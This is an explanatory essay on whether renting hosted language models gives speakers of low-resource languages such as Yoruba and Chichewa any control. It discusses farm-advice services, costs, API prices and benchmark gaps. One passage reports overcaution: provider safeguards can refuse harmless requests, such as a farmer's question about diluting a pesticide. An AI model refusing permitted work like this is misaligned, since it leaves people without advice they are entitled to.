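# Does API Access to Large Language Models Give Language Communities Control?

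## Hosted models, low-resource languages and the meaning of control

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives, which makes it useful for answering questions, translating and summarising. Most people who build products with LLMs rent access to one. They send text over the internet to a company's computers, receive the model's reply, and pay by the amount of text. The interface they use is called a hosted model API (application programming interface), and the company that trains or runs the model and sets the terms of access is called the provider. Renting gives speakers of languages with little digital text a technology they could hardly have built themselves, but on the provider's terms. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether it gives those speakers any control, partly because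 they mean different things by "control".

### One question from a farmer's phone

On 3 July 2024 the Nigerian company Crop2Cash opened a toll-free line that farmers can call for advice in Yoruba, Hausa or English, without a smartphone or an internet connection. Farmers would otherwise get this information from extension agents, each of whom serves about 10,000 farmers on average in Nigeria, according to GSMA's *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap*. Crop2Cash planned to add ten more languages and had added two by the time of GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025). The service reached 26,000 farmers within a year of its pilot, according to IndiaAI's *FarmAdvice*, a case study on an Indian government site.

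*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design shared by five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Suppose a small team builds a similar service in Yoruba with a rented language model, and a farmer calls to ask when to plant beans. The phone network carries the audio to the team's server, where a speech-recognition model turns it into Yoruba text. A translation model then turns the text into English, because the part of these services that works out an answer mostly runs in English. The team's software sorts the question and fetches a weather forecast. The language model receives the question, the forecast and passages from a library of farming manuals that the team has collected, and writes a reply. The reply is translated into Yoruba, and a speech-synthesis model reads it aloud. Each question needs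 at least four calls to a model, and in the paper's Swahili example the farmer hears the answer five to eight seconds after asking.

The call to the language model matters most for control. The team's server sends the provider a block of text and a key that identifies the team's account. On the provider's machines, a tokenizer that the provider fixed before training the model splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The model then computes its reply one token at a time from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The provider charges for both the tokens it receives and the tokens it returns. A text usually needs more tokens in a low-resource language than in English, and the ratio is called the token premium. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model, whereas the team has only the key to its account.

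A community doesn't have to rent every part of a system. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run under a licence. These made up over half of the models on the market in spring 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. UlangiziAI, a chatbot for Chichewa-speaking farmers in Malawi, used both open-weight and hosted models. According to NVIDIA, open-weight models such as Meta's MMS or a version of OpenAI's Whisper handled the voice memos, while photographs of sick crops went to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o.

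Developers can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Crop2Cash did this for speech recognition, and IndiaAI reports that accuracy on accented speech rose from 35% to over 90% within a year. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the provider keeps the altered weights. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* explains that the nonprofit fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini this way to reduce the running costs of its FarmerChat service.

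### Why the number of speakers does not settle it

A language is low-resource if it has little digital text, speech or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have marked up for a task such as picking out names. Hausa has over 40 million native speakers and Yoruba over 35 million, yet *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports little or no labelled data for either. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) adds that even the data that exists for such languages often represents them and their speakers' lives badly.

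The amount of web text in a language tracks its speakers' wealth and schooling more closely than their number. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that Icelandic accounted for 0.0415% of pages and Punjabi for 0.0074% in one 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, though Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers and Punjabi more than a hundred million. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) counts 53 African languages with an active Wikipedia. Together they hold less than 5% of all Wikipedia articles and make up under 0.5% of a large web corpus for training models.

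"Low-resource" is a relative label. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) gathered 19 billion tokens of text in 40 African languages, and Hausa, with 1.54 billion, is in the top tier. Hausa looks well supplied compared with Kanuri, another language of northern Nigeria, for which the project found little or no recorded speech.

Available data is the most common measure of whether a language is low-resource, but not the only one. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyses 150 research papers that use the term and finds that it refers to four kinds of resources: political and economic history; people and devices; artifacts such as dictionaries, datasets and software; and agency, meaning speakers' say in what anyone builds for their language. Languages that are similar in one respect can differ widely in the others. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland,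 fall into the same class by available data. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers and is endangered, but has fairly good digital support. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers, schools that teach in it and government backing, but weaker digital support. More training text would plausibly help Kalaallisut more than Cherokee, which needs young speakers first.

### Use without control

Agency is what critics of renting find missing. Their argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of cost. A fixed cost, such as collecting data and training a model, falls once, whatever the number of users; a marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request. The argument then runs:

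1. A capable model has a fixed cost that few language communities can meet. Hosted access removes it, since a customer pays only for requests.
2. The provider keeps the weights, and with them the decisions that shape the service.
3. Buying requests transfers none of those decisions to the buyer.
4. So speakers and developers gain use of the technology without control over it.

*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025), which tests models on Quebec French, argues that people who want a model to understand their dialect have to use an expensive proprietary one and send their data to a company that may reuse it. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) raises a similar concern about governments, whose services for citizens come to depend on models that no national institution governs.

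The second step is too strong. Crop2Cash chose the sources behind its advice, built classifiers that screen out harmful and non-agricultural questions, and has independent agronomists audit the answers every week. Collis and colleagues likewise found that supplying a model with chosen documents gives developers more influence over what it draws on, though mistakes still get through. A team that rents a model therefore decides a good deal about its service, but not how the underlying model behaves or the terms on which it remains available. The team does not choose the languages in the training data, the tokenizer, the price, or the safeguards, which are the training, filters and usage rules a provider uses to limit what its model will do. Safeguards can cause over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, such as a farmer's question about diluting a pesticide. The provider also sets the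 date of deprecation, the announced retirement of a model, after which requests to it fail.

Defenders of renting can accept all this and still argue that it matters little, because most people control very few of the technologies they use. Callers to the Nigerian hotline do not govern the phone network, which may well be less reliable than the model. IndiaAI reports carrier downtime of up to 60% in some regions, yet hardly anyone concludes that farmers should run their own phone masts. Farmers need a service that works at a price somebody can pay. Competition between providers may secure that better than ownership would, since a team that dislikes one company's terms can switch to another.

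Independence can also mean lower quality. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines. They value control more than most, yet members said that proprietary models handled diverse languages better and cost less for very long inputs. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models in the main languages of six countries and found that some home-grown models were much less accurate than foreign ones. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues at Stanford HAI advise policymakers to calibrate their dependence on others instead of aiming for full self-sufficiency.

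This reply is good on price, because providers that compete for English-speaking customers will hold down the price of a token for everybody, including Yoruba speakers. It is weaker on how well a model handles Yoruba, because a provider gains little by winning such a small market. Christian Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that market forces have not brought the necessary investment to low-resource languages and probably will not.

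The standard terms for this problem come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers of a declining firm can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. The firm can learn what is wrong from complaints, whereas it learns only that something is wrong when customers leave. Voice tends to weaken when exit is easy. In Hirschman's example of a failing public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people best able to explain what is wrong.

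Exit from a hosted model depends on the switching cost, what a customer must spend to move to another model or provider. Speakers of low-resource languages can also switch languages instead. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* notes that dialect speakers who turn to an open model must adopt the prestige form of their language to keep good results. Similarly, a bilingual Yoruba speaker can type in English. The provider then keeps the customer but gets no complaint about the model's Yoruba, and those who speak no English are left waiting for it to improve. Voice often amounts to an appeal. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) urges the big developers to form partnerships with neglected communities, but the developers are free to decline.

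### Seven powers

Companies and researchers often describe wider access as democratisation, as GSMA does with the Nigerian hotline. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) finds that 75% of papers making such claims do not state the goal. Where they do, it is mostly access and use. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings. Democratising use makes AI easier for many people to employ; democratising development lets more people help to design, adapt and examine it; democratising profits distributes the money more widely; and democratising governance distributes influence over decisions about the other three. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because the people affected might sometimes prefer less access. They place API access midway between closed and fully open sharing of a model. API access clearly widens use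 and opens development a little, but it does not by itself democratise profits or governance.

That is still too coarse for judging a particular service, because a customer can have some kinds of control and lack others. Seven powers cover most of what people on both sides of the dispute care about.

| Power | What it would mean for the Yoruba farm-advice service |
|---|---|
| To afford use | The team can pay for the calls of as many farmers as it hopes to reach. |
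| To inspect | The team, or a researcher it trusts, can find out what Yoruba text the model learned from and why an answer went wrong. |
| To modify | The team can correct the model's Yoruba and teach it local names for crops and pests. |
| To set the rules of acceptable use | The team or its users decide which questions about pesticides or animal medicines the model answers. |
| To keep the service running | A model that works this planting season works unchanged in the next. |
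| To withhold language data | Speakers can refuse the use of their recordings and writing for training, or attach conditions. |
| To leave at bearable cost | The team can move to another provider, or to its own model, without rebuilding the service. |

The first power in the table belongs to what Seger and colleagues call the democratisation of use. Inspection and modification belong to the democratisation of development, and rule-setting belongs to the democratisation of governance. The last power is Hirschman's exit. The table leaves out voice because it is a means of winning the other powers from a provider.

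Gaining one kind of control can mean losing another. A team that runs an open-weight model can inspect and modify it, but may no longer be able to afford to serve every caller. If speakers withhold their texts, all models have less of the language to learn from, whether or not they are accessed through an API. Speakers' power to withhold texts has little to do with API access, since a company that releases its model's weights can gather text without permission just as easily. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), a project that used commercial APIs to generate text in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin, acknowledges that the models had learned from communities' data, often without explicit consent. The project aimed to return some of that knowledge to the communities, and had to pay for API access to do so.

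### Whose control

"The community" in these debates may be the speakers of a language, the developers who build for them, a language authority, or a state. Their interests only partly overlap. A farmer wants sound advice in the village dialect. A developer wants low prices and a model that does not change without warning. A language authority may prioritize a standard spelling or custody of recordings, and a government may want independence from foreign firms or a say in what the model will discuss.

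Speakers and developers can disagree about which data to use. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describes a speech project for Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that recorded 24 hours of audio. Community members said it would be wrong to use the voices of people who had died, and the final collection came to 3.46 hours. This was a heavy loss of data for the engineers, but the speakers were exercising control over how the recordings were used.

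A state may not represent the interests of minorities within it. After independence, Kenya kept English for formal business and made Swahili the national language, and speakers of smaller languages such as Numma-guhooni have largely switched to Swahili. A Kenyan national model could reduce the country's dependence on American companies without doing anything for Numma-guhooni.

People who appeal to sovereignty may want opposite things. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) presents a model for Luganda, a language of Uganda. Its makers avoided closed commercial APIs and release their work under the Apache 2.0 licence so that it stays open to future generations, but the licence also lets any company use it. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) describes how Māori communities in New Zealand instead assert collective ownership of their language data as a *taonga*, or treasure, and hold that Māori should control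 who collects, stores and uses it. Providers have adopted the same vocabulary. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) documents how companies promote multilingual models in terms of cultural preservation, and its examples include a Cohere policy primer.

A provider's contract is with whoever opens the account, not with any of these groups as such. For a farm-advice line, that is the developer. A farmer who calls in Yoruba has no account and gets no notice when the provider retires a model. Any powers that come with API access belong first to the developer.

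## How hosted access lowers the fixed cost of language technology

A developer who rents a model does not have to pay for building one, and for most languages the cost of building used to rule the technology out. If a system has a fixed cost F and a marginal cost c, and people use it q times, each use costs on average

F/q + c.

Only the fixed part of the cost per use depends on the number of uses. Suppose a translation system costs $500,000 to build and almost nothing to run, and each speaker uses it once. It would cost $5 per user for a language with 100,000 speakers and half a cent per user for a language with 100 million.

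A company also has to consider what users will pay. If each user brings in p, the company breaks even at F/(p − c) users. At 50 cents a user, with running costs of 10 cents, the $500,000 system needs 1.25 million users. A language with 100,000 speakers has too few, even if the system would be worth far more than $5 to each of them. Poverty also makes it harder to break even because it lowers p, so even Hausa is a small market if few of its speakers can pay. Companies therefore had little reason to serve small or poor language communities, and left the work to governments, universities and donors.

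### What a team once had to build

Before general-purpose language models, each task usually needed its own model, and each model needed its own data. A translation system usually learned from many thousands of sentences paired with their translations. A speech recognition system learned from hours of recordings that people had transcribed. A question-answering service needed example questions labelled by topic, and it often gave scripted answers. *Farmer.Chat* (2024), a paper on the chatbot that Digital Green now calls FarmerChat, lists fixed dialogues and limited language support among the weaknesses of earlier chatbots.

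These costs multiplied with each task and language. A Yoruba farm line built this way would have needed five models: one for speech recognition, two for translation (one in each direction), one to sort questions and one to produce a synthetic voice. Ten more languages would have meant fifty more models, with specialists to train them and servers to run them. The team would also have had to spend the money long before anyone called. CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language technology, warns that nobody can build a dataset during a crisis, which is when people may need one most.

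A hosted model takes over some of these costs and leaves others where they were.

| Cost | Separate model for each task | Hosted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The team collects it | The provider has collected what it could find |
| Labelled examples | The team needs many for each task | The team often needs only a few, to instruct and test the model |
| Training | The team trains each model | The team trains nothing unless it fine-tunes |
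| Engineers | The team hires machine-learning specialists | Software developers can do most of the work |
| Servers for the model | The team runs them | The price per token covers them |
| Local facts, such as crop varieties | The team gathers them | The team gathers them |
| Checking by speakers | The team organises it | The team organises it |
| Phones, data, training and support | The team or its users pay | The team or its users pay |

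### How one model spreads the cost

The provider still has to recover its fixed cost, which is now enormous. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the cost of training a model at anywhere from $1 million to $400 million, with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But the provider spreads it over customers in every language it serves. Call their total use Q, and let f be what a team must still spend on its own language. The average cost for that language becomes

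F/Q + f/q + c.

Suppose a $100 million model serves 500 million people, and a team spends $20,000 on local facts and testing for a language with 100,000 speakers. The model and the local work each cost 20 cents per user. The total is 40 cents plus running costs, compared with $5 for the purpose-built system.

Du offers some evidence that providers spread the cost. Across 18 models, a doubling of training cost was associated with a price about 35% higher. But the sample is small, the result is only borderline significant, and competition could produce the same pattern.

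Renting almost eliminates the shared cost, but the local cost per speaker is still highest for the smallest languages, so they gain least under this formula. For Cherokee, with about 2,000 speakers, the same $20,000 of local work would cost $10 per speaker.

One model can serve many languages because they share its weights. Much of what it learns about bean pests from English text can help it answer a question in Yoruba, if it was trained on enough Yoruba to connect the words to the same ideas. Related languages can help each other more directly because they share vocabulary and grammar. Chichewa can benefit from text in Swahili and other Bantu languages. With this transfer, a small language needs less text of its own.

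Developers disagree about how many languages one model should cover. Stanford HAI's white paper *Mind the (Language) Gap* distinguishes massively multilingual models, which cover a hundred languages or more and come mostly from large American firms, from regional models trained on 10 to 20 low-resource languages. Massively multilingual models have the most customers to share their cost, while regional models can represent each language and its culture better but have fewer people to pay for them. Transfer from other languages also can't entirely replace text in the language itself. An article by CLEAR Global estimates that about 45 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough training data, so the model a provider has paid for may not yet serve most languages well.

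### What two services cost and whom they helped

Ulangizi, the Chichewa chatbot in Malawi, began as a pilot by the microfinance nonprofit Opportunity International. About 150 people tried it between February and April 2024, mostly farmers whom the nonprofit had trained to advise their neighbours, along with government extension agents. They sent questions over WhatsApp, and the chatbot answered from Ministry of Agriculture manuals. According to Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 4,000 questions cost about $300, or roughly $2 per user.

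That $300 does not cover most of what it took to create the service. Two technology companies, AIS and Gooey.ai, donated much of the development work, and the nonprofit supplied its advisers with smartphones. The nonprofit's chief technology officer, Greg Nelson, told Bloomberg, in a story carried by TechCentral, that the tool was easy to build but validation took time because the team had to find the right content, partners and languages. In one village in the story, 150 people had one smartphone among them, and an adviser typed the questions and read the answers aloud for those who could not read.

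The pilot provides modest evidence that the service helped. The chatbot answered 84% of questions. Satisfaction was 75% among users who favoured Chichewa and 41% among the others, which suggests that the language mattered. But only 30% of those trained were still using the service by the end, and the government agents, who knew more about farming, rated its accuracy lower than the farmer-advisers did. There was no comparison group, so its effect on harvests is unknown. Even a mediocre adviser could be useful in Malawi, where only about 13% of farmers regularly hear from a trained extension officer, according to International Food Policy Research Institute figures cited in the magazine D+C.

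FarmerChat is far larger. It had reached over 15,000 farmers in four countries by 2024, and Digital Green counted more than a million users in five countries by February 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the cost per farmer in India at $35 for traditional extension and $3.50 for Digital Green's earlier video service, and expects it to fall to as little as 35 cents with AI. OpenAI repeats the hundredfold saving as an early estimate. The 35-cent figure is a projection, and the $35 baseline makes the saving look large. Fifteen older digital advisory services averaged $1.75 per farmer a year in 2021, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, so the saving compared with those would be about fivefold.

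A low cost per farmer is good value only if the advice works. Devex adds that few of the older services both grew large and proved their value, and that text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso had limited effects. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyans by phone who had used FarmerChat that year. Of these, 78% said its advice had given them a much better season. The study also checked what farmers said they had done against the chatbot's logged replies, and found at least a partial match for 49% of the sample. This is better evidence than satisfaction alone, but some of those farmers might have done the same without the chatbot.

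The survey is even weaker evidence about low-resource languages. Just over half of the respondents had been to university or a polytechnic, and 72% were men. Some asked for simpler English, so they were evidently not getting their advice in a Kenyan language. Others complained that they had to buy mobile data to use the app.

*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a randomised trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, that should provide more conclusive evidence. The villages are divided into four groups of 150, whose farmers get FarmerChat, a motivational video, both or neither. The researchers plan to compare knowledge, farming practices, yields and income over two seasons, and the trial runs until March 2027.

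Better advice also depends on facts that no provider is likely to have collected. The Rockefeller Foundation, in its account of FarmerChat's development, contrasts telling a farmer to apply fertiliser with telling them to apply 120 kilograms of urea per hectare in two doses. Someone has to establish the right dose for the district and keep it up to date, whichever model is used.

### How API prices have moved

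The price of using the model itself has fallen steeply. The most useful measure is the price of a given quality of answer, since cheap tokens don't help if the answers are bad. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what models cost to run on standard tests by multiplying the tokens used by the price per token at the time. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated a yearly factor of 9 to 900, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models spend on reasoning before they answer.

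Rates of price decline varied widely around their average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A farm advice line that needs only plain answers may therefore see prices fall more slowly than a laboratory does, unless only the strongest models write good Yoruba. The tests are also in English, so they don't measure how fast the price of a given quality of Yoruba is falling.

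A fixed budget buys a better model each year. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models know about teaching. Among models priced at ten cents per million input tokens, the best score rose from 50% in April 2024 to 82% in June 2025.

Prices kept falling in 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) shows that GPT-5.6 Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50 by late September.

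On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, the average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). A service like a farm line would have saved less, because the average came to be dominated by automated agents, which mostly reread earlier text at a steep discount. Customers whose usage looked more like human conversation paid 41 cents per million tokens in November, half what they paid in January.

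Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that Google doubled the introductory prices of its flagship models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, on 1 December to $4 for input and $20 for output. Two cheaper Gemini 4 models kept their rates. Always using the strongest model is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew and did more reasoning.

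Suppose that a question to the Yoruba service, with its forecast and passages from farming manuals, takes 3,000 input tokens, and the answer takes 400 output tokens. At these prices, a million such questions would cost about $500 with GPT-6 Luna and $20,000 with Gemini 4 Argon. Speech, translation and the token premium for Yoruba would add to that, but a team that can use the small model will probably still spend more on one agronomist than on the language model.

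### Whether cheap entry is a form of control

Lower costs let more organizations decide whether a language gets a system and what it is for, a decision once limited to those with $500,000 to build one. Opportunity International could decide to offer Malawian farmers advice in Chichewa over WhatsApp, drawn from the ministry's own manuals, without first persuading a technology company that Chichewa was worth the investment. Someone who cares mainly about which tools exist in a language could reasonably call that control.

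The team controlled the product but had much less control over the model and voices it relied on. Ulangizi's designers thought fine-tuning would help the model interpret photographs of crops, but judged it too expensive. The voice feature drew 65% of users' suggestions for improvement, and Opportunity International noted that few AI voices were available for the region. The team could decide to offer spoken Chichewa, but the quality of the speech depended largely on what suppliers had already built.

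Providers also set prices, and although competition restrains those prices, no individual customer has a say in them. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at a temporary discount and made the discount permanent in August, whereas Google let its introductory rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon expire.

Hosted access also makes entry cheap for everyone. A foreign start-up can rent the same model as a Malawian cooperative and launch a Chichewa service without consulting any farmers. Once the model costs little, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for everything else, such as field staff, testing and phones. Opportunity International, whose funders included partners such as Cisco and Mastercard, paid for the Ulangizi pilot and looked to corporate and philanthropic donors to fund the expansion. Its staff had travelled to Malawi several times in 2023 to design the service with local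 farmer-advisers and the ministry, and Chichewa speakers influenced it largely through those visits. Cheap model access made the project affordable, but API terms do not require developers to make such visits.

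## How well hosted models work in low-resource languages

The provider of Ulangizi's rented model chose the training text, the people who would correct the model, and the languages to test before the team opened an account. How well the model worked in Chichewa depended on those choices.

### What the provider decides

A model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, so it gets little practice in a language that makes up little of that text. English accounts for 42.6% of the pages in Common Crawl and over 60% of the training datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Providers can depart from the web's proportions by dropping pages, repeating scarce ones or paying for new ones. About 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 was English, roughly double English's share of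 the web, according to the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*. Meta, by contrast, later trained Llama 4 on 200 languages and on ten times as many multilingual tokens as Llama 3, according to Somide's *The African Language Tax* (2026).

Next, people write sample answers and rate the model's replies, and the provider trains the model to produce the kind of replies the raters prefer. Much of what the model learns this way carries over between languages, such as answering the question asked. But only a rater who reads Yoruba can mark down a Yoruba reply that is grammatical but stilted, or that uses a word farmers wouldn't know. The provider decides which languages to hire raters for.

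Tests before release determine which faults a provider notices in time to fix. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. For GPT-5 it reported exam scores in a little over a dozen languages, of which only Swahili and Yoruba were from sub-Saharan Africa, according to *GPT-5*, an article in the trade magazine MultiLingual. If a new version gets worse at Chichewa, its speakers may be the first to find out. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes most languages as largely absent from existing evaluations. In February 2026 developers signed commitments in New Delhi that recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages.

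Customers rarely see these choices, though they can measure the result by trying the model. OpenAI lists the sources of GPT-5.6's training data as the public internet and material from partners, users, trainers and researchers. The list doesn't show how much of the data is in a language such as Yoruba.

### Scores for the newest models

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for its current Claude models in 14 languages besides English. The test is Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, which is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, so a model that answered 90% of questions correctly in English and scored 87% for Yoruba would have answered about 78% correctly in Yoruba. The table shows the range of scores that Anthropic reported for its models in October 2025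 in four of these languages.

| Language | Claude models, October 2025 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1–96.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 72.9–95.2% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7–89.5% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 46.1–78.9% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

In about a year, the best model's shortfall in Yoruba fell from 21% to 1.5%. The 2025 figures used a different translation of MMLU, which may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement is too large and consistent for that to be the main cause.

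The gap is widest in Haiku 5.5, the smallest model and the sort that a farm line can best afford. Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort setting, which lets it reason at length before answering. Callers who already wait five to eight seconds for a reply can't wait longer while the model reasons, so the Yoruba they get may be worse than the table shows.

Earlier models were much weaker in African languages. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80% in English, 27% in Yoruba and 6% in Amharic. GPT-4o was the usual reference point in 2024, and two collections of tests showed its weaknesses. The first, IrokoBench, includes AfriMMLU, a set of MMLU questions that professionals translated into African languages. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 88.6% of AfriMMLU questions correctly in English and averaged 62.2% across 16 African languages.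 The second, AfroBench, is broader, with 15 tasks and 64 languages, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). In Somide's average of three AfroBench tasks, GPT-4o scored 74% in Swahili, 69% in Hausa, 64% in Yoruba and 37% in Wolof, the main language of Senegal.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.6% on AfriMMLU in Yoruba, about 30% below its English score. The shortfall is now 1.5% for the best Claude model and 13% for the cheapest, though the comparison is rough because the tests and developers differ.

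Some figures still in use are out of date. The World Bank cites an average gap of 45 percentage points between English or French and 16 African languages, which is far larger than the gap for any leading model of 2026 on exam questions. It also repeats a claim that ChatGPT recognises only 10–20% of Hausa sentences. That can hardly be true of GPT-4o, which answered 68% of the AfriMMLU questions in Hausa correctly.

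The improvement is smaller on a harder task. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested whether models could work out the grammar of sentences in African languages, such as which verb a noun belongs to. Given one worked example, GPT-4o linked 46% of words to the correct word in the sentence, GPT-5.2 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. Gemini's scores ranged from 56% to 83% across languages. These results suggest that near-parity on exam questions overstates how well models handle these languages, although a model can give good advice without being able to parse sentences.

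### What translated tests miss

MMLU is an English-language test drawn largely from American exams. A translated version measures whether a model can access the knowledge it tests through another language, which a farm service also depends on. But a translated test contains no questions that only a Yoruba speaker would think to ask, and a model trained on the English original may only need to recognise it.

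Test results also depend on the quality of the translation. OpenAI used machine translation to test GPT-4 and switched to professional translators for o1, partly to be more confident in the Yoruba translations. Professional translators make fewer mistakes, but they write in the formal, standard language, while callers use dialect, mix languages and leave sentences unfinished. The World Bank describes an experiment in which researchers replaced one key term in formal Arabic sentences with its everyday Egyptian equivalent. One leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. Arabic has far more training text than Yoruba, so there is little reason to expect models to do better with Yoruba dialects.

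Multiple-choice questions also test reading much more than writing. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* tested older models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was much harder, particularly from English or French into an African language. If a farm line works in English and translates its answers into Yoruba, the model doesn't have to reason in Yoruba, but the line depends on translation in the direction where models do worst.

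Tests built from local material are a partial remedy. INCLUDE takes its questions from exams that countries set for their own students. According to a forum summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, the model scored 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. So the strongest models can answer many questions that don't come from American exams. But both scores are averages over many languages, so they can be high even if the model does badly in one of them.

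### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

Two papers reach different conclusions about whether the number of tokens a language needs predicts how well a model handles it. If it does, developers could estimate quality simply by counting tokens.

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on five AfriMMLU subjects in 16 African languages. For each subject and each of the ten models whose tokenizers they could examine, they fitted a line relating accuracy to the average number of tokens per word in each language. All 50 lines sloped downward, meaning that accuracy tended to be lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

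Somide studied only GPT-4o, in 15 languages, and found essentially no correlation between a language's token premium and its average score on three tests (Pearson r = 0.039, p = 0.891).

| Language | Tokens relative to English | GPT-4o's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 63.6% |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3% |

Wolof and Swahili need almost the same number of tokens, yet GPT-4o did twice as well in Swahili as in Wolof. It also did much better in Amharic than in Wolof, even though Amharic, which has its own script, needs nearly five times as many tokens.

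Somide divides each language's tokens per word by the English figure, but this doesn't explain why the papers' correlations differ, because dividing every value by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. The choice of tests doesn't explain much of the difference either, since the AfriMMLU scores in Somide's data give a correlation of about −0.06 on their own.

The choice of models matters more, because all 12 robust results in Lundin and colleagues' paper come from open-weight models, such as Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. None comes from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were available only as hosted models. GPT-4o's correlations ranged from −0.29 to −0.50, and only the one for geography was significant before the correction. Stronger models may be better at piecing a word together from fragments.

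Somide's sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 15 languages, a correlation of 0.039 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.54, which includes four of the five GPT-4o values that Lundin and colleagues report. Amharic is an extreme outlier that largely determines the slope of any line fitted to the data, although the correlation is still not significant without it. So for GPT-4o, the papers contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest.

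Both papers also discuss the amount of training text. Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, so a language that is scarce in the sample tends to be split into more pieces, and the model also learns less of it. Lundin and colleagues think their results probably reflect both effects, which they don't try to separate. Somide argues that script drives the token count while training text drives accuracy, so that Amharic suffers from its script and Wolof from a lack of text. This explanation fits the scores, but it is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't said how much Wolof text GPT-4o was trained on.

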